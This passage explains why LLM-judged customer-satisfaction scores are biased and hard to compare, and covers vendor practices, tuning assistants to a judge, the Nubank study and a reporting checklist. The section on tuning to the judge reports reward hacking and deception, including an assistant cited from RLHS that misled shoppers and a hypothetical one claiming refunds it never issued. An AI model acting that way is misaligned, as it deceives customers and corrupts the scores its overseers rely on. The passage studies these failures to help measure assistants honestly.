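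Dialpad tries to "pin" the average satisfaction predicted by AI CSAT to the buyer's survey average. This keeps the two figures consistent, but any bias in who answers the survey also affects the predicted average, so a buyer can't use it to check whether the survey is too optimistic.

Some products let the buyer change the results. Fin suggests tagging conversations with disputed scores and filtering them out of reports, and Front's *Smart CSAT* lets administrators edit or delete scores. If staff mostly challenge low scores, the reported satisfaction rate rises. For example, removing 50 dissatisfied conversations from 1,000 with a 70% satisfaction rate raises the rate to 73.7%.

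### Company against company

Two companies can't compare their satisfaction rates if they use different judges, because the rates may differ even when their assistants are equally good. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) had four models score the same replies to customer complaints for fairness. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B tended to give higher scores than GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

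The results may not be in the same unit. ServiceNow's *ITSM Virtual Agent Customer satisfaction analytics* reports an average score, while Fin reports the share of conversations that score 4 or 5. If half of one company's conversations score 5 and half score 3, its average is 4 and its satisfaction rate is 50%. If all of another company's conversations score 4, its average is also 4, but its rate is 100%. The results also cover different kinds of conversations, since Fin doesn't score phone calls and Cisco scores only phone calls.

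Fin's benchmark panel avoids several of these problems by showing customers their company's CX Score next to those of anonymous peers in the same industry, all scored by Fin's system. The companies still differ in what their customers ask, and the score counts complaints about products and policies. A shop with strict refund rules may therefore score lower than a generous one with an equally good assistant. Intercom advises comparing like with like, because a team that handles complex problems will score differently from one that handles routine requests.

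Fin's peer data are a fixed snapshot from December 2025 to March 2026, so a company that checks its position now is compared with its peers' rates from those months. A peer needs only 75 conversations involving Fin's assistant to be included. At a satisfaction rate of 75%, a sample of that size has a margin of error of about ±10 percentage points, not counting errors by the judge.

### When a team tunes the assistant to the judge

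A team that uses a judge to choose between versions of an assistant will gradually favour whatever the judge scores highly, including answers it scores highly by mistake. Suppose an assistant satisfies 80% of its users and the judge's specificity is 0.60. If the team rewrites the assistant's prompt so that its bad answers sound more convincing, and this lowers specificity to 0.40, the judged satisfaction rate rises by 4 points while the true rate stays at 80%.

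Chance can also inflate the satisfaction rate of the version a team selects. If a team tests 20 equally good versions, each on a different set of 300 conversations, and the true judged rate is 80%, the best will score about 84% by luck. The team should therefore measure the winner again on new conversations.

In one measured case, using judges to tune an assistant coincided with higher customer satisfaction. Gupta and colleagues used language-model judges to improve Nubank's card-delivery assistant over ten versions. The judges checked for specific failures, such as mishandling a card reissue or giving an overlong reply, rather than rating satisfaction. The team had tuned the judges' prompts to labels from three of the bank's analysts. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, four of these checks matched the analysts' verdicts 73% to 89% of the time on held-out cases.

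In A/B tests, versions of the assistant in which the judges found fewer failures generally had higher promoter scores from real customers. The two most improved versions cut the average failure rate by 20 to 25 percentage points, and their promoter scores were up to 37 points above the original's. Another version improved only slightly on both measures.

This doesn't prove that optimising for the judges' scores made customers more satisfied. Later versions could also do more, such as reissue a card without a human employee, which would improve both measures. The judges had also screened out versions they rated as unpromising before the A/B tests, so the tests couldn't show whether customers would have disagreed with those rejections.

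In Nubank's other assistants, the size of a judged improvement was a poor guide to the rise in promoter score. For debt management, judged failures fell by 3.5 percentage points and the promoter score rose by 40. For credit limits, two kinds of judged failure fell by 15 and 11 percentage points, but the promoter score rose by 4.5.

*Qualixar OS* (2026) summarises earlier work by Gao and colleagues in which training kept raising a model's score on a stand-in measure even after its true performance began to fall. In a related case, the assistant in *RLHS* learned to please shoppers by misleading them.

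Rewriting the judge's instructions may not fix this. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes six rounds of adjustments to a judge that evaluated a self-improving agent. Changing the rubric's requirements produced no improvement in rounds two to five, and the only gain came from fixing the order of the judge's output. The paper recommends adding ordinary software checks that can overrule the judge. For a shop, such a check could reject any version of its assistant that reports a refund without issuing one.

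A team that tunes an assistant to score well with a judge needs new human labels afterwards. The judge's error rate may be higher on the tuned version than on the old one, because tuning tends to produce the kinds of bad answer that the judge misses.

### What a reported rate should state

Fiedler's checklist for reporting a judge's results has seven items:

1. Say what the figure estimates and whether it is corrected.
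2. Treat a single system's rate and a comparison between systems as separate tasks.
3. Describe the calibration set, including its size and whether several systems share it.
4. Give intervals and explain which sources of uncertainty they include.
5. Give the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J, with intervals.
6. For a comparison, also give the difference in J between the systems, with its interval.
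7. Make a weaker claim if J is low or differs between the systems.

A satisfaction rate needs a few other facts reported with it, because a change in coverage or cut-off can alter the rate even if the assistant stays the same. The table uses invented figures to show what a shop might publish.

| Fact | Example |
|---|---|
| Target | The customer's own rating at the end of the chat |
| Population | All 10,000 chats closed in November; no phone calls; no scores removed |
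| Judge version | The exact model and its release date, unchanged since October |
| Rubric | The full prompt and its examples; the judge saw the chat and the order log |
| Cut-off | 4 or 5 out of 5 counts as satisfied; a 3 doesn't |
| Human labels | Ratings from 400 customers, out of 520 chosen at random and asked |
| Error rates | Sensitivity 85%, specificity 60%, measured on this month's chats and published with intervals |
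| Rate and interval | Judged rate 75%; corrected rate 78%, with a 95% interval from 74% to 82% |

The interval accounts for chance in which customers the shop sampled, but not for any difference between the 400 who replied and the 120 who didn't. To compare two rates, readers need all of these facts for both, with error rates measured separately for each assistant or month.
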